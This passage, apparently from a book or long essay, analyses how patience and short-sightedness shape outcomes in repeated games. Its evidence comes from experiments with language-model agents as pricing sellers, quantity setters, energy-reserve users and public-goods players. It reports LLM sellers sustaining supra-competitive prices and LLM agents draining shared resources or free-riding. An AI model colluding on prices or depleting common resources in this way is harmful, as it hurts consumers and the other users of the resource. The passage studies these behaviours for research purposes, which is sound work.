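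Newer models also tend to charge high prices. In February 2026, pairs of GPT-5.2 sellers with the profit prompt averaged $1.79. The size of the effect varies between models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price. With the undercutting prompt, only 29% did, and the average price was below the competitive price, even though these sellers were also told to maximise long-run profit.

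### Patient sellers with low prices

Two patient sellers can also end up with low prices if one of them can't see what the other charges. Suppose a seller notices its rival's price cut with probability ρ. The rival then needs a discount factor of at least

(D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

At a price of $1.80, this threshold is 0.26 if the seller always detects a price cut and 0.42 if it detects one half the time. The threshold approaches 1 as ρ approaches zero, because the seller then almost never punishes a cut.

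In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, hiding the rival's prices from one of two patient DeepSeek sellers lowered the average price to $1.58, slightly below the average in the pairs with different patience. In a representative run, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60. The informed seller first tried raising its price, got no response, and then settled at $1.55, only two cents above the best one-period reply. It therefore came closer to short-sighted pricing than the patient seller with a short-sighted rival did. This makes sense for a patient agent, because if its rival's price will stay the same whatever the agent does, the agent's best reply for today is also its best long-run price.

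More competitors can have a similar effect. Three patient sellers averaged $2.00, but four averaged $1.63, and five never met the stopping rule. The lowest price among the five averaged $1.51 in the last round. Keppo and colleagues describe this as 3% above the competitive level, but they use the benchmark for two sellers. The competitive price for five would be about $1.31, so the five sellers stayed clearly above it. A difference in model size had little effect on price. A patient 32-billion-parameter model and a patient 14-billion-parameter one averaged $1.78, though they took more than twice as long to settle as two copies of the larger model.

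Patient sellers that learn in different ways may also fail to keep prices high. Keppo and colleagues paired the DeepSeek seller with a Q-learning algorithm, the type that owners configured in the simulations described earlier. Such an algorithm keeps a table of values, Q(s, p), for charging price p in situation s. After it earns a profit π and arrives in a new situation s′, it updates the entry:

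Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ × the highest value in s′].

The learning rate α sets how much each new experience counts.

Q-learning sellers can keep prices high when competing with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated 1,000 pairs in the market that the language-model experiments later adopted. Each algorithm could choose from 15 prices and remembered both sellers' previous prices. With a δ of 0.95, the pairs gained an average of 85% of the extra profit available from full monopoly pricing, but learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

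Calvano and colleagues also made both algorithms less patient. The profit gain fell from over 80% to 16% at a δ of 0.35, and part of that 16% may only reflect the limited set of prices the algorithms could choose from. In theory, a δ of 0.35 is still high enough to sustain a price of $1.88 and almost the full monopoly profit, so the algorithms charged less than their patience allowed. Below 0.35 the gain rose slightly, which the researchers attribute to δ also affecting how fast the algorithms learn.

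Q-learning algorithms with a δ of 0.95 didn't sustain high prices against the patient DeepSeek seller. Keppo and colleagues first trained the algorithms in pairs until their behaviour was stable. Against DeepSeek, the lower of the two prices in round 1,000 averaged $1.51 when the algorithm stopped learning after this training and $1.58 when it continued to learn. Neither pairing met the stopping rule. These figures cover only the lower price in a single round, so they aren't directly comparable with the averages for pairs of language models.

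Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning algorithm can't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues found that the prices and punishments a Q-learning pair develops depend on the pair's history. This may also matter, because a newcomer wouldn't have learned how to respond to those prices and punishments. In either case, both sellers had a high δ, so an observer who inferred impatience from their low prices would be wrong about both.

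### Sellers that choose quantities

When sellers choose quantities instead of prices, their actions are usually strategic substitutes. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, gave Gemini Pro agents different horizons in such a market and in a related game where agents bid for shares of a resource. When prompted to consider only the current round, the agents made their best one-period replies and settled at the equilibrium. When prompted to maximise their total over several rounds, they recognised that the game was repeated but changed their actions slowly and cautiously, and their final actions depended on their starting ones.

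When the prompt didn't mention a horizon, the agents' choices became unstable, and they seemed to switch at random between short-run and long-run play. Their behaviour also depended heavily on the model. An owner who leaves the horizon out of the prompt therefore can't assume that the agent will be either patient or short-sighted.

The quantity game also has a patience threshold. In one version, a seller that brings x units earns 15x minus x times the total quantity. In the competitive equilibrium, two sellers bring 5 units each and earn 25 each. If both cut back to 3.75, each earns 28.1. If one of them then switches to its best reply, 5.625, it earns 31.6 for one round. The threshold is about 0.53, the same as for the two price-setters in the introduction.

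Yao and colleagues found that agents could reach 3.75 each within five rounds, after one of them cut back and the other followed. But the prompts for cooperative play helped them considerably. The one they print, from the bidding game, explains the benefit of joint restraint and advises the agent to signal, match and punish. Cooperation under such a prompt shows that the agents could follow a long-run strategy, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would find one themselves.

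The agents also did not respond to each other as if their quantities were strategic substitutes. When the researchers made one seller cut back to 2.5, the other brought 3.75, although its best one-period reply would have been 6.25. Like the reciprocating students at Tilburg, it returned to cooperation instead of taking advantage of its rival's restraint. In another run, an agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in the second-to-last round and then made its best one-period reply in the last, when there was no future cooperation left to protect.

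Yao and colleagues did not pair a patient agent with a short-sighted one. In their game, a patient seller could exploit a rival that always makes its best one-period reply, as Rowena did with Colin. If the patient seller brought 7.5 units to market, the rival would cut back to 3.75. The patient seller would then earn 28.1 instead of 25, while the rival's profit would fall from 25 to 14.1. The larger total quantity would also lower the market price. When sellers set prices instead of quantities, a far-sighted seller leads a short-sighted one to raise its price, and both gain.

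*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* reports the experiment closest to this pairing. When two GPT-4 sellers competed, they restricted their output, and the average price ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level across runs. When GPT-4 faced a program that made its best one-period reply, the price was within 1% of the competitive level in all three runs. GPT-4 therefore stopped restricting its output, but it didn't produce so much that the program would cut back, as a far-sighted seller would in Yao and colleagues' game.

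The same pattern held in markets with five firms of different sizes. When GPT-4 ran all five, the four larger firms restricted output and prices rose 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The smallest firm, with a 5% market share, offered more than its competitive quantity and more than doubled its profit, as expected when quantities are strategic substitutes. When the program took over the two largest firms, the remaining GPT-4 sellers moved close to their competitive quantities and the price fell almost to the competitive level.

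## Four language-model agents drawing on one energy reserve

Overfishing does more lasting harm than flooding a market. A seller that floods a market lowers today's price, which can recover tomorrow, but the fish that one boat takes can't breed, so every boat then has less to catch. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled two far-sighted users of such a resource. If one becomes short-sighted, the other should take less, but the stock still shrinks.

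In a 2026 experiment, four copies of one language model shared an energy reserve. When energy was scarce, they drained the reserve, although none had a short-sighted partner to copy.

### The fishery model

In each period, two users take some of the fish. If they leave an amount R, the next period's stock is R<sup>α</sup>, where α is between 0 and 1, so leaving 1% more fish raises the next stock by about α%. Stock is measured in units that make an unfished stock settle at 1. Each user discounts later periods by δ and values a catch by its logarithm, so doubling a catch always adds the same value.

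Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, derive the solution step by step. Suppose that the other user leaves L fish. A user who takes c of them wants to maximise

ln c + [αδ / (1 − αδ)] × ln(L − c).

The first term is the value of today's catch, and the second is the value of the fish left for later. The best choice is c = (1 − αδ)L, so each user should take a fixed share, 1 − αδ, of what the other leaves. The more one takes, the less the other should take, so catches are strategic substitutes.

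If αδ is 0.8 for both users, each takes a fifth of what the other leaves, or 16.7% of the stock. If one user's αδ falls to 0.5, that user takes 44.4% and the more patient user cuts back to 11.1%. The table also gives the long-run stock when α is about 0.84, which makes δ 0.95 for the patient user and 0.59 for the other.

| Users | Share each takes | Total share | Long-run stock, compared with no fishing |
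|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient users acting as one | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Two patient users acting separately | 16.7% | 33.3% | 11.5% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 11.1% and 44.4% | 55.6% | 1.3% |
| Two short-sighted users | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.3% |

The patient user's cutback offsets only a fifth of the short-sighted user's increase. At first, the short-sighted user's catch more than doubles. As the stock shrinks, that catch drops to less than a third of its old level, while the patient user loses over 90% of its own. Breton and Keoula (2014), in *A great fish war model with asymmetric players*, also found that differences in patience strongly affect how users share the resource.

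In the mixed pair, the patient user takes a smaller share than before, the opposite of what a loss of patience would produce. An observer who saw only the total catch and assumed that the two users were alike would estimate a δ of about 0.73 for both and wrongly conclude that the patient user had become less patient.

Even patient users overfish in this model when they act separately. Two of them take a combined 33.3% of the stock each period, when 20% would be better for both. Each has less reason to leave fish because the other will take a share of them. The problem grows with the number of users. According to a formula in Alderborn and Marín-Solano (2025), *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, four users with an αδ of 0.8 would together take half of the stock each period.

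Amir and Nannerup prove that the problem disappears if the users commit in advance to a full schedule of catches. Neither can then adjust its catch to the stock it finds, so neither takes more when the other saves fish, and they settle at 10% each. Two patient users who were strategically myopic, each treating the other's future catches as fixed, could therefore preserve more fish than two who foresaw each other's reactions.

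Users who remember past catches can also agree to take 10% each and threaten to return to 16.7% permanently if anyone cheats. With the patient users' numbers above, that threat is strong enough to keep both to the agreement.

Evidence from real fisheries is mixed. Alderborn and Marín-Solano cite a study of Brazilian shrimp fishermen, in which the impatient ones used gear more likely to deplete the fishing grounds. Another study, in Zanzibar, found that less patient fishermen caught less, perhaps because they had invested less in equipment.

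### The energy-reserve experiment

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar problem. Four agents acted as prosumers, households or businesses that both produce and use electricity. Each produced a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needed 10 kWh at night. If every agent saved its whole surplus in its own battery, each would still be 2.75 kWh short, so the group needed 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve.

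The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started half full. Its daily regrowth was

r × level × (1 − level/capacity),

which is greatest when the reserve is half full and falls to zero when it is empty or full. The researchers varied only the regrowth rate r in the main conditions, so that peak regrowth was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a day. In the last two conditions, agents that met all of their needs from the reserve would eventually drain it.

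Each agent decided how much of its surplus to store and how much to contribute to the reserve. It also chose how much energy to request at night and how much of its 3 kWh of flexible demand to switch off. If requests exceeded the energy available, each agent received the same fraction of its request, and expensive electricity from the grid covered the rest. Heavy use and very low levels reduced the reserve's capacity.

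Each run used four copies of the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, and each model had ten runs in each condition. A run lasted 24 rounds, but the agents didn't know this. The prompt told each agent to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasted. Agents couldn't communicate. They saw the current state of the reserve but no record of what the others had taken.

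The main measure was the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the level at which the reserve regrows fastest. A gap of 0.4 means the reserve ended the night 40% below that level on average.

| Peak regrowth (the group needs 11 kWh) | 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

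The agents preserved the reserve when regrowth could meet their needs and drained it when it couldn't. For each model, every run with peak regrowth of 10 kWh had a larger gap than every run with 11 kWh. The agents also drained the reserve when regrowth was faster and demand was proportionally higher, so slow regrowth can't explain the result.

The next table covers the scarcest of the main conditions, in which peak regrowth was 9.17 kWh.

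| | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in rounds 1–12, relative to peak regrowth | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.11 |
| Runs in which the reserve was effectively empty | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average round when this first happened | 19.8 | 17.0 | 14.3 |
| Grid electricity used over the run | 16.8 kWh | 39.7 kWh | 28.4 kWh |
| Capacity lost by the end | 4.9 kWh | 6.9 kWh | 7.2 kWh |

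The average reserve dropped below the level at which it grows fastest between rounds 5 and 7. An empty reserve can't regrow without new contributions, and none of the groups restored theirs. The agents used between 93% and 99% of their grid electricity in the second half of the runs, so they suffered the consequences of draining the reserve themselves.

Gemini drained the reserve more slowly than its request rate suggests. Its agents asked for about 13.6 kWh a night, or 1.48 times peak regrowth, but would have needed only 11 kWh if they had stored their whole surplus. They must not have stored all of it, and they probably put some of the rest into the reserve and took it out again at night.

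If each agent had switched off about half a kilowatt-hour of flexible demand each night, the group's needs would have roughly matched the reserve's peak regrowth. That is much less than the 2.75 kWh each agent was short every night once the reserve was empty.

### What patient planners would have done

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks to find out whether the depletion was avoidable. In the first, a planner chose one policy for all four agents to maximise their total service over time. In the second, each agent maximised only its own service and took the others' policies as given. Both benchmarks counted a kilowatt-hour from the grid as twice as bad as a kilowatt-hour of demand switched off, and both discounted later rounds by δ.

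When δ was 0.95, the reserve gap was zero under both benchmarks in all the main conditions. The planner's result shows that the agents could have preserved the reserve. The second result is more surprising because it suggests that self-interested agents needn't drain the reserve if they are patient enough. In Levhari and Mirman's fishery, by contrast, even patient users take too much. One likely reason is that a fisher always gains from a bigger catch, while an energy user gains nothing from electricity beyond its needs.

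The second benchmark changes quickly at lower values of δ.

| δ of self-interested agents | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve gap, peak regrowth 10 kWh | 0.356 | 0.211 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| Reserve gap, peak regrowth 9.17 kWh | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.326 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |

In both conditions, GPT's average gap lies between the values for discount factors of 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's lies between the values for 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's is close to the value for 0.90. The difference between 0.95 and 0.90 is larger than it looks, because a payoff ten rounds away keeps 60% of its weight at 0.95 but only 35% at 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers, but don't claim to have measured any model's actual discount factor.

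Grok may have been much more short-sighted than 0.90 suggests. Suppose four agents follow a simple rule: store the whole surplus, switch nothing off while the reserve lasts, and request everything they still need. The experiment's equations then give reserve gaps of 0.36 and 0.58 and early requests of 1.11 times peak regrowth, and the reserve runs out in round 14. All of these figures are almost identical to Grok's.

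The benchmark gaps at 0.90 are also the same, so self-interested agents with that δ already show no restraint, and a lower δ couldn't make them take more. Grok's behaviour therefore fits any δ of 0.90 or below, including zero, where an agent just covers tonight's demand.

The condition with faster regrowth also makes it hard to assign each model a single discount factor, δ. In that condition, the benchmark gap at δ = 0.90 was only 0.193, while the gap was 0.630 for GPT and Gemini and 0.717 for Grok. GPT and Gemini would need a lower δ here than in the other conditions. A fixed degree of impatience doesn't explain that difference, but a fixed habit of covering current demand might.

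The benchmark may also exaggerate how carefully a patient, self-interested agent would treat the reserve. Its agents can't change policy during a run, so they can't draw freely at first and then switch off flexible demand once the reserve is gone. The language models evidently did something like this. After its reserve ran out, a Grok group faced a shortage of about 11 kWh a night for around ten nights, but it used only 28.4 kWh from the grid in the whole run. Switching off demand halves the penalty for an empty reserve, which makes depletion more tempting. Depletion was still bad for the group, because each agent had to switch off far more demand than early restraint would have required.

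### Short-sightedness without a short-sighted partner

No agent in any run was instructed to be short-sighted. All four were copies of the same model with the same goal, and they couldn't see one another's choices, so the short-sighted behaviour needn't have spread from one agent to another. If a group combining a supposedly patient model with a short-sighted one drained the reserve, researchers would need to check how the patient model behaved among its own copies before attributing the result to the short-sighted one.

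Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, poor understanding of regrowth and failed coordination could all have produced the results. Poor understanding is quite plausible given the prompt. The agents were told that more energy flows in when the reserve has room and none when it is full, but not that the inflow shrinks when the reserve is nearly empty. An agent could reasonably conclude that drawing the reserve down would speed up its recovery. Each agent saw the expected inflow for the current day but had no record of earlier days, so it couldn't see the inflow falling along with the reserve.

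The prompt warned agents that drawing the reserve down heavily would reduce its future capacity for everyone. But it also told them to limit both their use of grid electricity and their switching off of flexible demand, which was their main way to draw less from the reserve. It called grid electricity expensive without giving the two-to-one penalty used in the benchmarks. An agent following these instructions might have avoided switching off any demand while the reserve could still supply it.

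An agent may also give later rounds less weight because it doesn't know how long the run will last. If it cares equally about every round but thinks that each has a 10% chance of being the last, it should behave as if its δ were 0.90. The 10% estimate would be a reasonable guess for a run of unknown length, and the agent wouldn't be impatient.

Failed coordination is another possibility. One agent could have kept the group's demand down to the reserve's peak regrowth by switching off about 1.8 of its 3 kWh of flexible demand, but it would have borne the burden alone while the other three benefited. The four could easily have shared the burden, but they had no way to arrange this or to check that the others were doing their part.

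Model size probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small versions of their developers' models, but Grok-4.3, which isn't labelled as one, did worst. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort in the scarcest main condition, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463, which could easily be chance, and Grok's hardly changed. Gemini's instructions hadn't changed, so its original behaviour probably came at least partly from failing to work out the consequences.

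### GovSim and the greedy newcomer

GovSim, the shared-resource test mentioned in the introduction, provides more evidence on forecasting. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five copies of a language model a resource such as a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit, so five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. The agents choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took and then talk before the next month.

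With several of the weaker models, the reserve collapsed in the first month of every run, and each agent collected 20 units out of a possible 120 over the year. GPT-4o did best, followed by Claude 3 Opus, which kept the reserve from collapsing for all 12 months in 47% of runs. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers still use the test. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied it to teams of three and five agents.

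Piatti and colleagues then told the agents, in a sentence added to their memory, that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups survived four months longer on average. Because the researchers had not asked the agents to care more about the future, the improvement suggests that many had failed to foresee the collapse. The added sentence also gave the sustainable amount, so the agents no longer had to calculate it. A similar sentence in the energy experiment would have helped to distinguish ignorance about regrowth from impatience.

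Models that did better on separate tests of the necessary reasoning also survived longer. The best predictor was how often a model chose a sustainable catch when asked on its own, although none did so more than 30% of the time. Conversation, which was not available to the energy agents, made up for some of this weakness. The four most successful models overused the resource by 22% when they could not talk, but usually agreed on limits at or below the sustainable amount when they could.

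In the lake example, a patient agent should sometimes copy short-sighted ones. Suppose the other four agents take 10 tons each. The fifth could take the remaining 60 tons at once and get nothing afterwards, or take 10 tons every month. If the months continue indefinitely, restraint is the better choice when δ is at least 0.83. But if the fifth agent expects the others to empty the lake this month, it should try to take as much as it can, however patient it is, because any fish it leaves will be gone. Levhari and Mirman's users never face this choice, because each always leaves some fish.

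Piatti and colleagues tested how one greedy agent affects an established group. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to develop a sustainable arrangement. A fifth agent then joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. It had not seen the earlier months. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, and average survival dropped from 9.3 months to 6.6.

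The share of catches above the sustainable level rose from 10.8% to 15.7%, an increase small enough for the newcomer to have caused alone, so those figures don't show that the original four became greedy. In one run that the researchers describe in detail, the original four influenced the newcomer. It took a large catch in its first month, then reduced its catches to match the group's limit after discussions with the others.

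The newcomer's instructions made it selfish but not necessarily short-sighted, since a selfish agent that looks ahead also has reason to preserve the fish. It might have taken a large first catch because it didn't know the group's rules or because it didn't foresee the damage. Taking less later could also have been the best choice for a selfish agent, given what it had learned, so the run doesn't show that it had come to care about the others.

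## Groups that mix cooperative and self-interested language models

Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to a fishing group, but we can't tell from their figures whether the original members became greedier too. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tracked each kind of agent separately. They formed groups of four from two 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, in every possible mix. GPT-4o usually answers straight away, while o1 is a reasoning model that works through a problem at length first.

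### GPT-4o and o1 in the same group

The agents played a public goods game, in which group members can contribute to a project that benefits everyone. In each of 10 rounds, every agent received 100 points and either kept them all or contributed them all. The project doubled the contributions and split them equally among the four agents, so a contributor got back only 50 of its own 100 points. The table shows one agent's earnings for a round.

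| Other members who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent contributes | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Agent keeps its points | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |

An agent always earns 50 more by keeping its points, but a group in which everyone contributes earns twice as much as one in which nobody does.

Li and Shirado ran each mix of GPT-4o and o1 agents 100 times. Groups of four GPT-4o agents contributed almost all the time, and groups of four o1 agents about 20% of the time. In even mixes, GPT-4o began at about 95% and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o's rate then fell more than o1's rose, until there was little difference between them and the group's average had dropped from about 57.5% to below 50%. GPT-4o's decline was steeper in groups with more o1 agents.

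Groups made up only of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups made up only of o1 agents earned 740. These figures seem to count what a group gained beyond the 4,000 points it received over the 10 rounds, since full cooperation would have added another 4,000. If so, the GPT-4o groups achieved 98% of the possible gain and the o1 groups 19%. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less often and still received its share of the project's returns. But groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

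The experiment also included groups made up only of GPT-4o copies, which serve as a control for the mixed groups. GPT-4o kept contributing among its own copies, so the drop in its contributions in mixed groups was a response to o1.

### Why GPT-4o contributed less

In these games, o1 deliberated longer than GPT-4o, taking about 26 seconds to answer rather than about 2, but cooperated less, so carelessness can't explain the lack of cooperation. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o write out 15 steps of reasoning in a one-round version of the game, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. An agent that maximizes only its own points in that round should keep them.

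The payoffs don't explain the decline either. In Haltiwanger and Waldman's argument, rational agents follow naive ones because the naive agents' actions change the best reply. Here, contributing loses an agent 50 points whatever the others do. If GPT-4o had been responding only to the payoffs of the current round, its partners would not have affected its choices. It may have been reciprocating, as many people do, or learning from its results that contributing lowered its score.

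A patient agent could also have had a good reason to stop contributing. Suppose that some members of the group are willing to contribute until another willing member keeps its points, and then stop permanently. With four willing members, each earns 200 a round. One that keeps its points earns 250 in that round and 100 in each later round, so cooperation can last if δ is at least one-third. If one member never contributes, the other three earn 150 each and need a δ of at least one-half. If two members never contribute, the remaining two earn 100 each, the same as if nobody contributed, so they have no reason to keep contributing, however patient they are.

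GPT-4o's decline in the even mixes is therefore not evidence that it became short-sighted. But o1 contributed some of the time, and more as the rounds went on, so a patient agent might have had reason to keep encouraging it. Li and Shirado didn't move any agents to new groups, so their experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have started contributing again among cooperative partners.

The levels of cooperation may also depend on the wording of the prompt, including the order of the options. Li and Shirado always listed contributing first, as Option A. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that swapping the order of two actions could lower one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. This matters less for comparing GPT-4o with o1, because both were given the same wording.

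### Selfishness or a short horizon

Li and Shirado first told the agents that future interaction was uncertain, and in later prompts told them only that they would play again with the same group. An agent might keep its points because it doesn't care about the others, because it gives later rounds little weight, or because it thinks each round may be the last. o1's results fit all three explanations. GPT-4o's willingness to contribute in a one-round game can't come from patience, since there was no later round. The experiment therefore mixed more generous agents with more selfish ones, and their time horizons are unknown.

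Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tried to separate selfishness from a short horizon. They had small open models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against programs that were either generous or extortionate. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, sometimes calculated the expected payoff for a single round and concluded that it should defect. The researchers then added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total score. With the reminder, Qwen cooperated 80 percentage points more often with generous partners than with extortionate ones, up from 53 without it, and its cooperation with generous partners stayed high throughout the game.

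The reminder didn't change the payoffs or include an instruction to care about the partner, so at least some of Qwen's defection came from considering only the current round. The reminder didn't help Llama-3.1-8B, which lacks extended reasoning. Because the reminder also hinted at the answer, the result doesn't show that Qwen would have considered later rounds without it.

The last round of a game with a known length is another test, because strategic cooperation should have collapsed by then, as it did among the Tilburg students. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. In the last round with generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if its partner had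 a good reputation, but not if its partner had a bad one. GPT-5.2 had mostly cooperated with these partners until then, which suggests it was self-interested but not short-sighted.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found the same pattern in Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated more than half the time through round 9 of 10 and never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, hardly ever cooperated in any round. Such behaviour could come from a short horizon or from reasoning backward from the last round. If both players will defect in round 10, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 9, and so on back to round 1. Li and Shirado avoided this problem by not telling the agents how many rounds there would be.

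### How newer models respond to their partners

Li and Shirado concluded that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found similar behaviour in a 15-round public goods game in which agents could reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, while the reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 and eventually contributed nothing. Each group consisted of seven copies of one model, so the experiment shows that cooperation can collapse without a different kind of agent in the group, but it did not test whether one model influences another.

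Reasoning didn't always lead to free-riding. On its low and medium settings, o3-mini mostly contributed a fixed, moderate amount. In Li and Shirado's one-round game, turning on extended reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contribution rate only from 99% to 93%.

The link between reasoning ability and cooperation looks weaker still in newer models. Affonso tested 25 models, including several from 2026, and found that a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was. Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected in the previous round.

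| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first three models appear to adjust to their partners, whereas GPT-5 Mini and Nano mostly defect with anyone. Some of the opponents were programs that copied the model's own moves, so part of the pattern may reflect the model's influence on its opponents. De Melo and colleagues assigned the partners, which makes their comparison cleaner. The three recent reasoning models they tested cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones.

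Extortion still rewards steady cooperation, so the models probably earned less by refusing to cooperate than they could have. Their refusal looks more like reciprocity than the best reply of a patient, self-interested agent.

Reciprocity can also make cooperation decline even if no agent changes its rule. Suppose two agents start by cooperating and then follow the rates in the table for Claude Opus 4.6. Each occasionally defects after its partner cooperates, and the partner nearly always defects in response. By round 10, each would cooperate only about 59% of the time. GPT-4o's cooperation could also have declined because it followed a fixed rule of reciprocating.

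Cooperation can spread in a similar way. Jung and colleagues had groups of five copies of the same model play one another in pairs, and told some copies to keep cooperating even if their partners defected. With two such cooperators in a group, the other three copies cooperated more if the model was a reasoning model. Among the other models, they cooperated less overall. However, each of the three played half its matches against the two cooperators, so the reasoning models may have become more cooperative only with those two and not with one another.

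Researchers who prompt a model to act as a self-interested group member need to check how the prompt changes its behaviour. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, tested seven frontier models and found that the same instruction to be rational had opposite effects on different models.

### A 2026 study that reports no adaptation

Nobody seems to have repeated Li and Shirado's full set of mixes with 2026 models. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which covers five recent models, is perhaps the closest study. An important difference from Li and Shirado's work is that partners' contributions change an agent's best reply in its game.

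Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of 10 rounds. If the pool ends below 120, which is 20 units each in an equal split, there is a stated probability that a disaster occurs and everyone loses their remaining units. When that probability is 90%, a player should give 20 if the other five give 100 in total, and 10 if they give 110. If they give only 80, the player could reach the target only by giving up all 40 units, so it should give nothing and hope to avoid the disaster.

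The lack of adaptation mentioned in the title is mainly a failure to adjust to risk. Four of the five models gave about 20 units at every positive level of risk, although the group would be better off giving nothing when the risk is below 50%. The models also rarely found the best reply to scripted partners, playing perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games. In all 186, the best reply was to give an equal share.

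They did respond to their partners, though, as the average contributions show.

| Units given, out of 40 | Among its own copies | With five partners that give nothing | With five partners that always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

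The best reply to either kind of scripted partner is to give nothing, because the target is either out of reach or certain to be met. Claude and GPT reduced their contributions in both cases, but not to zero. They didn't know that their partners were scripted, so some early contributions may have been a sensible way to find out how the others would respond. Qwen gave more when its partners gave nothing. Gemini mostly kept giving its usual 2 units a round until its contributions could no longer affect the result.

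For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in how much the model gave, while risk explained almost none. So these models adjusted their giving to their partners, but seldom in the way that would have earned them the most.

### Group failures that don't show agents changing

Huynh and colleagues also mixed two models in the same group. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups did. Qwen usually gave its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth, which left the pool just short. The Gemini agents carried on as before and can't have picked up this behaviour, because the game ended before they could respond.

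A similar explanation could also account for the results of several other studies. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) put one uncooperative agent in groups of four in GovSim. Groups of GPT-5-mini preserved the resource for all 12 rounds when every agent cooperated, but lasted an average of 6 rounds with the uncooperative agent. One agent can exhaust the resource alone, because even if the other three each take a sustainable eighth of the fish in a full lake, the fourth can take everything that remains.

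The rates of overuse give some indication of whether the other agents also exceeded the sustainable limit. The planted agent made a quarter of all catches, so it could account for excessive catches only up to 25% of the total. In the GPT-5-mini groups, 17% of catches were above the limit, so the planted agent could have made all of them. In the GPT-4.1-mini groups the figure was 34%, so other members must have exceeded the limit too. They needn't have become greedier, because the limit falls as the stock shrinks, and an agent that takes the same amount every month will eventually exceed it.

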